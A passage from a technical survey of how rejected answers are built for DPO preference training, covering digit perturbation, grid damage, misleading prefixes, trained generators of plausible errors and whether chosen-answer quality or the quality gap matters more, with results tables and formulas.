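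An incorrect revision is still useful if it is better than the original, because the two can form a wrong-over-wrong pair. Producing one is easier than solving the problem, but the reviser still has to know which changes are improvements. On a hard proof or scientific question, the model would have to find an error it had just failed to avoid, without being able to check its answer by running a program or counting requirements. None of these experiments tested self-revision under those conditions.

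## Damaging good answers to make rejected ones

Breaking a correct answer is much easier than repairing a wrong one. A developer who has some worked solutions, but no collection of natural mistakes, can keep each solution as the chosen answer and damage a copy of it to make the rejected one. These perturbation-based negatives take almost no effort to make, and the labels are usually right because the developer introduced the error. The main worry is that artificial errors may be very different from the mistakes the student model makes.

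### Replacing the digits

Lahlou and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K, whose 7,473 training problems come with step-by-step solutions. Their procedure works on single steps:

1. Split every solution into steps, which gives about 34,000 steps.
2. Train the student with SFT to write each step from the question and the earlier steps.
3. In each step that contains digits, replace every digit with a random one from 0 to 9. If the result is the same as the original, try again.
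4. Train with DPO to prefer the original step to the damaged one.

In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The correct step contains "48/2 = 24", while the damaged step has "32/4 = 19" in its place and is otherwise identical.

They also tried taking the rejected step from a weaker model. This differs from pairing whole answers from two models, because the chosen step still comes from a correct solution. The table shows Falcon2-11B's results on the GSM8K test.

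| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.66 |
| SFT | 55.43 |
| DPO, random digits | 58.91 |
| DPO, random digits, three damaged versions of each step | 59.29 |
| DPO, steps from Gemma-2B-it with random digits | 53.68 |
| DPO, steps from Llama-7B with random digits | 56.10 |
| DPO, steps from the student after digit training, with random digits | 55.65 |

The test has 1,319 questions, so the sampling error is about 1.4 points for one score and at most about 1.9 points for the difference between two models. The random-digit method scored 3.5 points (46 questions) above SFT, which is probably a real gain. Using two more damaged versions of each step added only 5 correct answers. No result with weaker models' steps clearly differs from the untrained model's score.

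Lahlou and colleagues chose the final training settings by GSM8K test score, which probably inflates the results a little. But they tuned those settings using pairs made from Llama-7B's steps, so the tuning can't explain why plain digit damage did better than those pairs. They also report a score of 58.30 for what appears to be the same digit experiment, so repeated runs may vary by at least half a point.

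Digit damage also improved Mistral-7B. With solutions from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it raised Falcon2-11B's accuracy on AQuA's test from 31.5% to 37.4%, while SFT on the same solutions brought no gain. However, that test has only 254 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 3 points.

### Why weak models' steps needed damage too

A weak model often gets a single step right. Asked for the first step in the clips problem, Llama-2-7B-chat worked out that Natalia sold 24 clips in May. Using this step as a rejected answer would teach the student to avoid a correct step. A version of DPO designed for unreliable labels didn't help, so Lahlou and colleagues also randomised the digits in the weak models' steps, which they found essential for good results.

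A program can make a correct step wrong by replacing its digits with random ones, which leaves the wording unchanged. If Llama or Gemma writes the rejected steps instead, they are in that model's style, while the chosen steps are in the style of GSM8K's solutions. The student can then lower the loss partly by avoiding the other model's phrasing.

Using three rejected steps per chosen step made this contrast clearer. Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.4% with Gemma's steps and from 56.1% to 54.5% with Llama's, but didn't fall with plain digit damage. The drops are not much larger than the sampling error, but they fit Curci and colleagues' explanation that more pairs from the same two sources only repeat the same stylistic clues.

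Correct text after an edit can lower the chosen answer's probability. When Lahlou and colleagues added the rest of the correct solution after both the original and the damaged step, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. The fall is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction the theory predicts. Ending both answers at the damaged step avoids most of the problem.

### What random digits can teach

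The calculation "48/2 = 24" has five digits, and random replacement leaves each one unchanged one time in ten. The first digit therefore differs in 90% of damaged copies, so the correct and damaged steps diverge at a number that the student only has to copy from the question.

A pair would test arithmetic more directly if "48/2 =" stayed intact and only the result changed, but all three digits stay the same in only about one in a thousand copies. DPO still raises the probability of 24 after "48/2 =", as SFT would, and lowers the probability of 19 after "32/4 =", where 19 is also wrong. However, most pairs mainly contrast copying the right number with copying a wrong one. A developer who wants to improve calculation could damage only the number after the equals sign.

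### From crude damage to plausible errors

Using random digits is one of the cruder ways to damage a good answer. The table shows several kinds of damage, using the earlier problem about a shop that sells 48 bikes in April and half as many in May. The examples are only illustrations, since most of these methods were designed for other tasks.

| Kind of damage | Possible rejected step |
|---|---|
| Random symbols | "; lamp 7 % the of 3" |
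| Random digits | "32 / 4 = 19 bikes in May" |
| Edited rule | "48 × 2 = 96 bikes in May" |
| Omitted step | "The shop sold 48 bikes in the two months" |
| Rewritten reasoning, same result | "The program printed 24, so it sold 24 in May" |
| Misleading prefix | "Half means half a dozen, so 48 − 6 = 42 in May" |
| Trained generator | "Half as many again is 48 + 24 = 72 in May" |

**Random symbols.** Lahlou and colleagues claim, without testing it, that an arbitrary string of tokens would teach the student nothing useful. The way DPO's gradient weights each pair supports this claim. Suppose a rejected answer has 50 random tokens and training lowers the log-probability of each by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin reaches 5 and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007. The pair then has almost no further effect, and the student has learned only to avoid gibberish. If only five tokens were wrong,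 the same change in each would leave the weight at 0.38. Pan and colleagues also argue that once the two answers differ enough, making the rejected one worse may add little.

*DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and similar collections. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The chosen answer is the correct grid. The researchers made the rejected answer by either damaging that grid directly or changing the rule that produced it.

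The second approach uses puzzles whose rule exists as a short program. It either reverses a common part of the program or uses GPT-5.4 to rewrite the program so that it does nearly the opposite. The new program produces a tidy grid that follows the wrong rule.

The next table compares four ways of damaging the grid directly. It shows the average gain over SFT for three students on five benchmarks, then the same average without the smallest benchmark.

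| Damage to the correct grid | Average gain | Without the smallest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in some cells, or swapped cells at boundaries | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Moving the whole grid's contents | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Smoothing blocks, or removing small objects | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Thinning, thickening or outlining shapes | +2.0 | +1.3 |

Scores on the smallest benchmark are consistent with a test of just 46 puzzles, so one student model's 8.7-point gain would be only four more puzzles solved. Random noise did about as well as more structured damage, and no kind of damage was clearly best.

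Changing the rule gave no clear advantage either. On the 400 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, reversing part of the program raised scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points, about the same as damaging the grid. Yang and colleagues report an overall gain of 2.48 points, but their headline scores use whichever kind of damage worked best for each student and benchmark, so they are probably inflated.

When a task has a fixed procedure, a developer can list the ways it goes wrong and make rejected answers that contain each error. In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained image question-answering models to work through named safety steps, which they call virtual tools. One step checks what the image shows, another predicts possible harm and a third decides whether to refuse. A model made the rejected answers by taking good sequences of steps and omitting an essential step, choosing an unsuitable one or breaking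 the logic between steps.

DPO on 18,654 such pairs improved on SFT. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with the top safety rating rose from 65.9% to 70.8%, and the share with the top helpfulness rating rose from 50.4% to 58.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the safety share rose from 73.2% to 77.0% and the helpfulness share from 61.6% to 73.2%. However, SFT used only 6,000 examples, so DPO also gave the students many more good answers. It is unclear how much the designed errors contributed, because there was no SFT run on the chosen answers and no DPO run with ordinary sampled mistakes as the rejected answers.

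**Rewritten reasoning.** A rejected answer can also have the right result but a worse argument. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studied models that solve competition problems with Python. One model had to find every set of six consecutive integers with a certain property. It ran a search and took the sets it found as evidence that there were no others, without proving it.

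To discourage this, they instructed GPT-4.1 to treat code output only as a hint, and used its correct solutions as chosen answers. To make the rejected answers, the same model rewrote passages that came after the code so that they relied on the output and skipped steps in the argument. The intermediate and final results stayed the same, so the student couldn't tell the answers apart by their correctness.

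| GPT-4.1 with Python | Correct answers | Steps missing from the argument | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0% | 49.9% | – |
| With the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% |
| After DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% |

The trained model did better on all three measures than the instruction that produced its chosen answers, as would be expected if it learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers and didn't just imitate the chosen ones. But the preference figures cover only problems with correct final answers, at most about 275 of the 1,000, so their sampling error is at least 3 points. A separate model that checks individual steps also rated the trained model's solutions lower than the original model's, at 83.3% against 85.9%.

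**Misleading prefixes.** A developer can get a bad answer from the student by misleading it first. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted pairs of good and bad reasoning about safety policies. They first sampled several responses to each prompt from a trained model and used a safety classifier to pick the best and worst. Both followed the policies closely, so a model could learn little from the pairs.

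They then had a second model write false beliefs to place before the prompt, and improved those beliefs over 100 rounds using the classifier's scores. With these beliefs, the student's reasoning followed the policies much less well. The chosen answers came from the same student without the beliefs, so both answers in a pair have the same source. This method produces larger differences between the answers than ordinary sampling does, but it works less well on models with strong safety training because they are harder to mislead.

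**A trained generator.** Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, went furthest towards plausible errors. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The reward for a solution was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C & \text{right format, wrong final answer} \\ \lambda_c C & \text{right format, correct final answer} \\ -1 & \text{wrong format,} \end{cases}$$

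where $R$ is a reward model's rating of how good the solution looks, $C$ is a judge's rating of the reasoning, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ set how much each counts. The generator therefore does best when it makes a mistake that the reward model doesn't notice. In one example, its wrong solution scored 3.34, higher than a correct solution at 3.21 and far above an ordinary mistake at −3.13.

Of the methods covered here, this one needs the most resources. It requires an answer key to train the generator, as well as a reward model trained on correct and incorrect solutions. Once trained, the same generator can supply rejected answers for several student models.

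### Comparison with ordinary mistakes

Di and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison between manufactured errors and natural ones. They took three students already trained with reinforcement learning and used each student's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The rejected answers were either ordinary sampled mistakes or plausible mistakes from the generator.

The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores. The paper's own averages are too low because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight.

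| Student | Before DPO | Ordinary mistakes | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible errors gave the best results for every student, but they improved on the model before DPO by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper highlights a rise from 11.0% to 14.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, which is about one extra problem out of 30. The abstract's average improvement of 2.03% doesn't match these scores.

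Plausible errors have a larger lead over ordinary mistakes, but much of it comes from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Two of the students trained on ordinary mistakes scored 21.2% on it. Random guessing would give about 25%, so training may have disrupted how they answered, whether or not it also weakened their reasoning. Without GPQA, plausible errors still lead for both Qwen students, but ordinary mistakes lead for Llama, by 28.5 to 27.8.

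The generator is a Qwen model, which may partly explain this. The Llama student sees errors written in another model family's style and could learn to reject that style. A generator trained from Llama would be a fairer test.

### Dropping a constraint from the prompt

For instruction following, a developer can damage the prompt instead of the answer. *CARL* (2026), a study of planning tasks, uses a valid answer to the full prompt as the chosen one. The model then answers the same prompt without its constraints, and that answer becomes the rejected one. If the task is to plan a weekend in Rome for under €300, the rejected answer might be a good plan that costs €600.

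A rejected answer written without seeing the prompt's constraints can still meet them by chance. If a prompt has three constraints and the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each, one rejected answer in eight meets all three and isn't worse than the chosen answer. A checker for each constraint would catch these cases.

*VCIFBench* (2026), which covers instructions about videos, combines this method with direct damage. GPT-5.2 wrote chosen answers for 540 tasks. A smaller model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, then made two rejected answers for each task, one by answering without the constraints and the other by breaking a single constraint in the chosen answer. Direct damage isolates the constraint better because the rest of the answer stays the same. But the smaller model sometimes made superficial changes that left the constraint intact, and people had to correct those examples.

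A constraint can also be reversed. A 150-word answer is wrong if the prompt asks for fewer than 100 words but right if it asks for at least 100. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) uses this idea, though it acknowledges that some constraints can't be reversed. The method also needs a clear judgement of whether an answer follows each constraint, which is easy to make for a word limit but harder for a request to sound warm.

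Reversal, like Wang and colleagues' reverse pairs, may help keep the student from learning to avoid reasonable answers. An answer written without constraints is often a sensible reply to a slightly different request, so it shouldn't appear only as the rejected answer.

### Damaged answers that are still good

All of these methods assume that damage makes an answer worse. To test what happens when it doesn't, Di and colleagues stopped requiring the generator's final answer to be wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time without earlier reinforcement learning, on the resulting pairs, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3 to 27.0. The full method raised the average to 34.5, so the harm from rejecting good solutions can evidently exceed the benefit of rejecting bad ones.

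A program should confirm that the damaged answer differs from the original, because some edits change nothing, such as removing small objects from a grid that has none. Lahlou and colleagues made this check for digits, and a random change to a calculation will almost certainly make it wrong.

It is harder to check whether reasoning has been damaged. A computer search can prove a claim about fifteen cases but not one about infinitely many, so rewriting a solution to rely on code invalidates some arguments and only shortens others. The final answer is correct either way, so checking it doesn't reveal whether the argument is still valid.

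### Errors the student would never make

If a student makes a particular error with probability $p$, eliminating that error can directly raise its accuracy by at most $p$. Falcon2-11B would rarely write "32/4 = 19" in a problem that contains neither 32 nor 4. If it did so once in a million attempts, preventing the error would directly raise its accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Any useful gain has to come from the student learning something more general, such as copying numbers carefully, or from the chosen steps becoming more probable.

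Errors from the student itself might therefore work best, but Lahlou and colleagues' experiment wasn't a fair test of this. They used steps from the student after a first round of DPO, but also randomised the digits in those steps, which removed the student's real arithmetic mistakes. They got 55.65%, less than with plain digit damage.

Yang and colleagues describe a puzzle where the student had left some small areas unfilled. Removing small regions from correct grids produces very similar errors, and the student solved the puzzle after training. This illustrates how matching the student's mistakes could help, but it is only one puzzle.

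The results from the trained generator suggest otherwise. According to an automated classification, ordinary mistakes were mostly errors of logic, while the generator's were mostly false facts and misused theorems. Its errors were less typical of the students, yet they worked at least as well for the Qwen models. Perhaps closeness to a correct solution matters more than resemblance to the student's usual mistakes.

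Before training, a developer can use the reference model's log-probability for each damaged answer to measure how likely the student is to write it. Discarding the least likely answers would remove many of the crudely damaged ones, although the comparison is only fair between answers of similar length.

### Learning to spot the damage

A student can also learn to recognise the damage without learning to solve the task. In the clips problem, the first number in the correct step is 48, which appears in the question. A random replacement gives 48 only one time in a hundred, so a student could identify the damaged step about 99% of the time, with no arithmetic, by checking whether the first number appears in the question. Random digits also produce numbers such as 07, which almost never occur in real solutions.

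The trained generator had a similar weakness when Di and colleagues removed the format requirement, because it could earn the reward for a wrong answer by leaving out the final answer or presenting it incorrectly. A student trained on those solutions averaged 31.5 in mathematics, down from 33.3 before training. The student may have learned more about formatting than about errors in reasoning.

Varied damage should make such shortcuts less useful. Yang and colleagues found that all three students did slightly worse when GPT-5.4 had edited the rules of 200 puzzles than when it had edited 100 or 400. They suggest that GPT-5.4 kept making the same few kinds of edit, which dominated the smaller sets. That is plausible, but the drops amount to about two to four puzzles, so chance explains them just as well.

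In the same study, when each student simply answered the 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, DPO raised the scores of two students by the equivalent of one puzzle and left the third unchanged. The larger gains appeared only with a system that generates many candidate grids and uses the model's probabilities to choose between them. Across the six benchmarks, about half of the extra puzzles solved came from choosing better among candidates that the system had already found.

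Learning to recognise wrong answers can be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will write better answers. To check whether the model has learned to recognise real mistakes or only artefacts of the damage, the developer could collect correct answers and natural mistakes on new problems, then measure how often the model gives the correct answer the higher implicit reward. If it almost always ranks correct answers above damaged ones, but ranks them above natural mistakes no more often than before training, it has learned to spot the damage.

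## Does the gap matter more than the quality of the chosen answer?

A developer can widen the quality gap in a pair by making the chosen answer better or the rejected answer worse. Bad answers are much easier to get, so it matters which change helps the student more. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that the gap mattered more once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the choice of student can't explain the disagreement.

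### The argument from the ideal student

Pan and colleagues start from the formula that explained earlier why training on pairs from two models can overshoot. If $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chosen answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is the same for the rejected answer, the ideal student is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

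The proof assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent given the prompt. It doesn't assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it also covers labels that come from a rule such as model size.

Pan and colleagues base their main argument on a special case. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the student becomes an exact copy of whatever wrote the chosen answers. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a student to write much better answers than the chosen ones.

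That conclusion depends on the value of $\beta$. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, the reference model is right 30% of the time and the chosen answers are right 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal student is also right 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in their training, the exponent is 10 and the ideal student is right 97% of the time. Real training stops long before that, but the formula allows the student to be right more often than the chosen answers.

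When answers are simply right or wrong, the formula uses the ratio of the chosen answers' odds of being right to the rejected answers' odds, not the absolute quality of the chosen answers. If the chosen answers are right 90% of the time and the rejected ones 80% of the time, the odds are 9 and 4, a ratio of 2.25. The earlier example, with rates of 20% and 10%, has the same ratio, so the student makes the same gain, from 30% to 49% with $\beta = 1$. The useful signal in Geng and colleagues' theorem for logistic regression also depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good the better one is.

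The formula can also be written as a balance of three forces. The ideal student minimises

$$D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_w) - D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_l) + \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The pull towards the chosen answers and the push away from the rejected ones have equal weight, so any advantage for the chosen side has to come from the data.

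Pan and colleagues give a better argument that the quality of the rejected answers may not matter much. If the chosen answers almost never contain a certain kind of mistake, the ratio for that mistake is small whether the rejected answers contain it often or only sometimes. In the next table, the student initially gives 50% right answers, 30% small slips and 20% nonsense. The chosen answers are 90% right, with 5% of each kind of mistake, and $\beta = 1$.

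| Rejected answers | Right | Small slip | Nonsense | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small slips | 20% | 70% | 10% | 95% |
| Mostly nonsense | 20% | 10% | 70% | 93% |
| Mostly right | 80% | 10% | 10% | 69% |

Replacing small slips with nonsense makes the rejected answers much worse but hardly changes the result. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this argument, which the last row shows. When the rejected answers are nearly as good as the chosen ones, little signal remains.

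### Answers that never appear in the data

Pan and colleagues also prove that a step of DPO training leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the preference data. They conclude that a dataset needs good answers, because DPO can't otherwise make them more likely. If this were true of real models, training on wrong-over-wrong pairs could never raise a right answer's probability.

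The proof treats each answer's log-probability as if it could change without affecting the others, but in a real model the same parameters produce every answer. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose even though no pair contained it. Benchmark questions don't appear in the preference data either, so DPO could improve benchmark scores only if training on some answers changes the probabilities of others. Even with no shared parameters, the probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one answer's probability must lower the probability of others.

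The theorem is still useful for describing which answers DPO directly makes more or less likely. An answer outside the data can become more likely only through carry-over from training on other answers, which is harder to predict and can also make the answer less likely.

For answers that do appear in the data, Pan and colleagues prove that whether training raises or lowers an answer's probability depends on how often the answer wins its comparisons and how often the student's implied rewards predict that it will win. At the start of training, the predicted win rate is 50% for every answer. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore gains probability at first, but it loses some if the student comes to predict 90%. The actual win rate depends on the other answers in the comparisons, so the same good answer can gain probability in one dataset and lose it in another where it is mostly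 compared with better answers.

### When DPO turns into imitation

Another theorem from Pan and colleagues covers training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the student writes new rejected answers as it learns. In this setting, DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen answers. The reason is that pushing down random samples from a model has no effect on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

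While the implied rewards are small, the weight on each pair is close to 0.5, so the gradient terms that lower the probability of the rejected answers cancel out. This leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, multiplied by about $\beta/2$, and a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Pan and colleagues tested this prediction on UltraFeedback prompts. The table compares SFT with two kinds of DPO, all using the same high-quality chosen answers.

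| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, student writes the rejected answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst available answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The first two rows are close, as predicted. But the last row, which comes from a different experiment in the same paper, is higher than the second on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. The chosen answers are the same, so the student seems to have learned something from fixed bad answers that it didn't learn from its own current answers.

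The theorem also doesn't apply to pairs from two weak models, because the rejected answers come from a fixed source that is worse than the student. With these pairs, SFT on the chosen answers makes the student worse while DPO improves it, so the two methods are not equivalent.

### Experiments that change one answer at a time

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They used a reward model to score the answers and sort them into five tiers from best to worst. They then kept one side of the preference pair fixed and varied the other. Each result is the average of three training runs.

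The table shows the gap in reward score and the student's average over the five benchmarks above, calculated from the individual results.

| Pairs | UltraFeedback gap | UltraFeedback average | Open Assistant gap | Open Assistant average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5 | – | 54.5 |
| Best over high | 2.3 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 56.1 |
| Best over medium | 3.3 | 62.8 | 2.3 | 56.4 |
| Best over low | 4.0 | 62.8 | 4.0 | 56.1 |
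| Best over worst | 7.6 | 64.3 | 5.0 | 56.6 |
| High over worst | 5.3 | 62.5 | 3.2 | 54.9 |
| Medium over worst | 4.4 | 60.2 | 2.7 | 55.0 |
| Low over worst | 3.6 | 59.8 | 1.0 | 53.5 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best, with the worst answer always rejected, added 4.4 points on UltraFeedback and 3.1 on Open Assistant. Worsening the rejected answer from high to worst, with the best answer always chosen, added 2.3 and 0.5 points.

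This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the chosen answer's quality, because the gap also widens as the chosen answer improves. Comparing rows with similar gaps is fairer. On UltraFeedback, "best over low" (gap 4.0) scores 3 points higher than "low over worst" (gap 3.6), so the quality of the chosen answer mattered apart from the gap.

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the effect. Leaving it out changes the order on UltraFeedback, where "high over worst" then averages 70.4, ahead of "best over low" and "best over medium" at 69.9 and "best over high" at 69.1. On the remaining four benchmarks, a wider gap more than made up for a slightly worse chosen answer.

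Pan and colleagues ran a cleaner test by swapping rejected answers between datasets, which changes the gap but not the chosen answers. The first two rows below have the same chosen answers, as do the next two.

| Chosen answer's score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
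| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap at about 3.5 added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The second row also scores higher than the third, although its gap is less than half as wide. This is the best evidence that the quality of the chosen answers can matter more than the gap.

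However, this evidence is mostly about chat. A reward model measured the quality of the answers and another model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, so the two models may be biased towards the same styles. On GSM8K word problems, the scores in the first five rows are within a point of one another, less than the sampling error for one score.

Another experiment suggests that other improvements help more when the chosen answers are good. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues took the best of eight answers from the student and added it to the pair. It replaced the chosen answer if it scored higher, and the rejected answer otherwise. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 with the best tier of chosen answers, and from 25.8 to 27.7 with the medium tier. However, the 25.8 appears to be the low tier's score. The medium tier scored 26.7 in the main experiment, so its gain may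 have been only 1 point.

### Twenty-one pairings of Qwen models

Geng and colleagues varied the gap in a different way. They took the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a preference dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. The larger model's answer was always the chosen one, and every dataset used the same 100,000 prompts. To measure the gap, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

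The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points. Beyond that, nearly all the datasets did about equally well. The official Tülu 3 preference data followed the same trend. Its chosen answers average 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen 2.5 3B. Both datasets have gaps above the 0.55-point level, which helps explain why the weak pairs matched the official data.

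To study the quality of the chosen answers, Geng and colleagues grouped the datasets by which model wrote them and took the best result from each group.

| Chosen answers | Effect of SFT | Best effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than the student (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | Harmful | Small gain |
| About as good as the student (Qwen 2.5 3B) | No gain | Large gain |
| Stronger than the student (7B to 72B) | Gain that grows with quality | Little more than with 3B |

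DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. The student had already been trained with SFT on strong answers, which probably reduced the benefit of further SFT.

Taking the best result from each group favours larger models, because each model is paired with a smaller one, and the 72B model has six possible partners while the 1.5B model has one. The larger models still did little better than the 3B model despite this advantage, which makes the levelling off more convincing.

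Only the pairings of the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than before training. Both the chosen and the rejected answers lost probability during training on these two datasets. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement does more harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

That is plausible, but pairing the 32B model with the 14B model should have caused the same problem, and the student didn't end up below its starting point. The size of the gap alone doesn't explain the harm either. When both answers are excellent, a developer can't assume that training will help if the chosen answer is only slightly better than the rejected one.

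The 21 pairings also don't fully separate the gap from the quality of the rejected answers, because wide gaps mostly come from pairings with a weak rejected model. The results could mean that DPO needs a certain gap, or that it needs rejected answers no better than the student's own.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The studies' findings conflict most clearly on whether a student can do much better than the chosen answers it trains on. The next table compares the gains from the best dataset in each study.

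| Benchmark | Best-scoring answers over worst-scoring | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +23.8 | +23.9 |
| GSM8K | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| MMLU | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| IFEval | +3.1 | +7.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +15.4 | +10.9 |

The answers from a 3-billion-parameter model helped the student about as much as the best answers Pan and colleagues could find. The two studies used different prompts, numbers of pairs and test settings, and Geng and colleagues reported their best run instead of an average, so small differences between the results aren't meaningful. But on AlpacaEval 2, the student trained on the 3B model's answers scored about twice as high as the 3B model itself, so the quality of the chosen answers didn't limit the student's score there.

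Much of the remaining conflict may arise because the studies tested different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers matters when it is well below the student's level, and some of the lower tiers in the other study were probably that weak. Training on "low over worst" pairs from Open Assistant cut the student's IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, as one might expect if the chosen answers were worse than its own. UltraFeedback includes answers from models as weak as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model would show how many tiers fell below them.

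The choice of benchmarks also matters. The quality of the chosen answer has its strongest effects on AlpacaEval 2, which makes up one fifth of the five-benchmark average and one eleventh of the average used for the Qwen pairings. A developer who wants better chat answers therefore has more reason to seek good chosen answers than one who wants better reasoning.

The formula is also limited by its assumption that the two answers are independent. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a model learns from comparisons with and without this assumption. Its result agrees with the formula when the answers are independent. When they are not, training finds the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the comparisons in the data, which can be quite different from those the formula gives.

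Suppose four answers form a chain in which D beats A, A beats B, and B beats C, each in 90 of 100 comparisons.

| Answer | Times chosen | Times rejected | Ratio | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90 | 10 | 9 | 6.6 |
| A | 100 | 100 | 1 | 4.4 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2.2 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0.11 | 0 |

A beat B nine times out of ten, but the two look equally good if we only count how often each answer is chosen and rejected, because A had harder competition. The Bradley–Terry scores account for this, so an ideal student would learn to prefer A.

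Pairs from two models that answer separately meet the assumption, and Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can guarantee it by drawing good and bad answers from separate sources. Revision pairs and perturbation-based negatives violate it completely, because one answer is an edited copy of the other. Taking the best and worst of several samples also violates it. The formula therefore fits pairs from two weak models best, but its author's claim of a ceiling is least accurate for those pairs.

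High-quality chosen answers can also fail for reasons that neither account covers. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' comparison of four datasets, DPO on fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo lowered the student model's score, even though those answers were much better than the student's own.

### A gap can be too wide

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled hundreds of answers from the student and paired the best with the worst, a method that should work well if wider gaps are always better. They tried it with four students from the Llama and Mistral families, using a reward model to score the answers to UltraFeedback prompts. They measured the result with AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

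Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 23.8%. It reached 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The test has 805 questions, so each figure has a sampling error of up to 1.8 points. The rise from 5 to 20 samples could be chance, but the later decline is less likely to be. None of the other three student models improved steadily with more samples either.

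To find out which side was responsible, Xiao and colleagues picked answers from seven positions in each prompt's score distribution: the lowest score, the highest score, the mean $\mu$, and one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. They trained every student on all 21 pairs of positions. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a follow-up with 400 samples per prompt.

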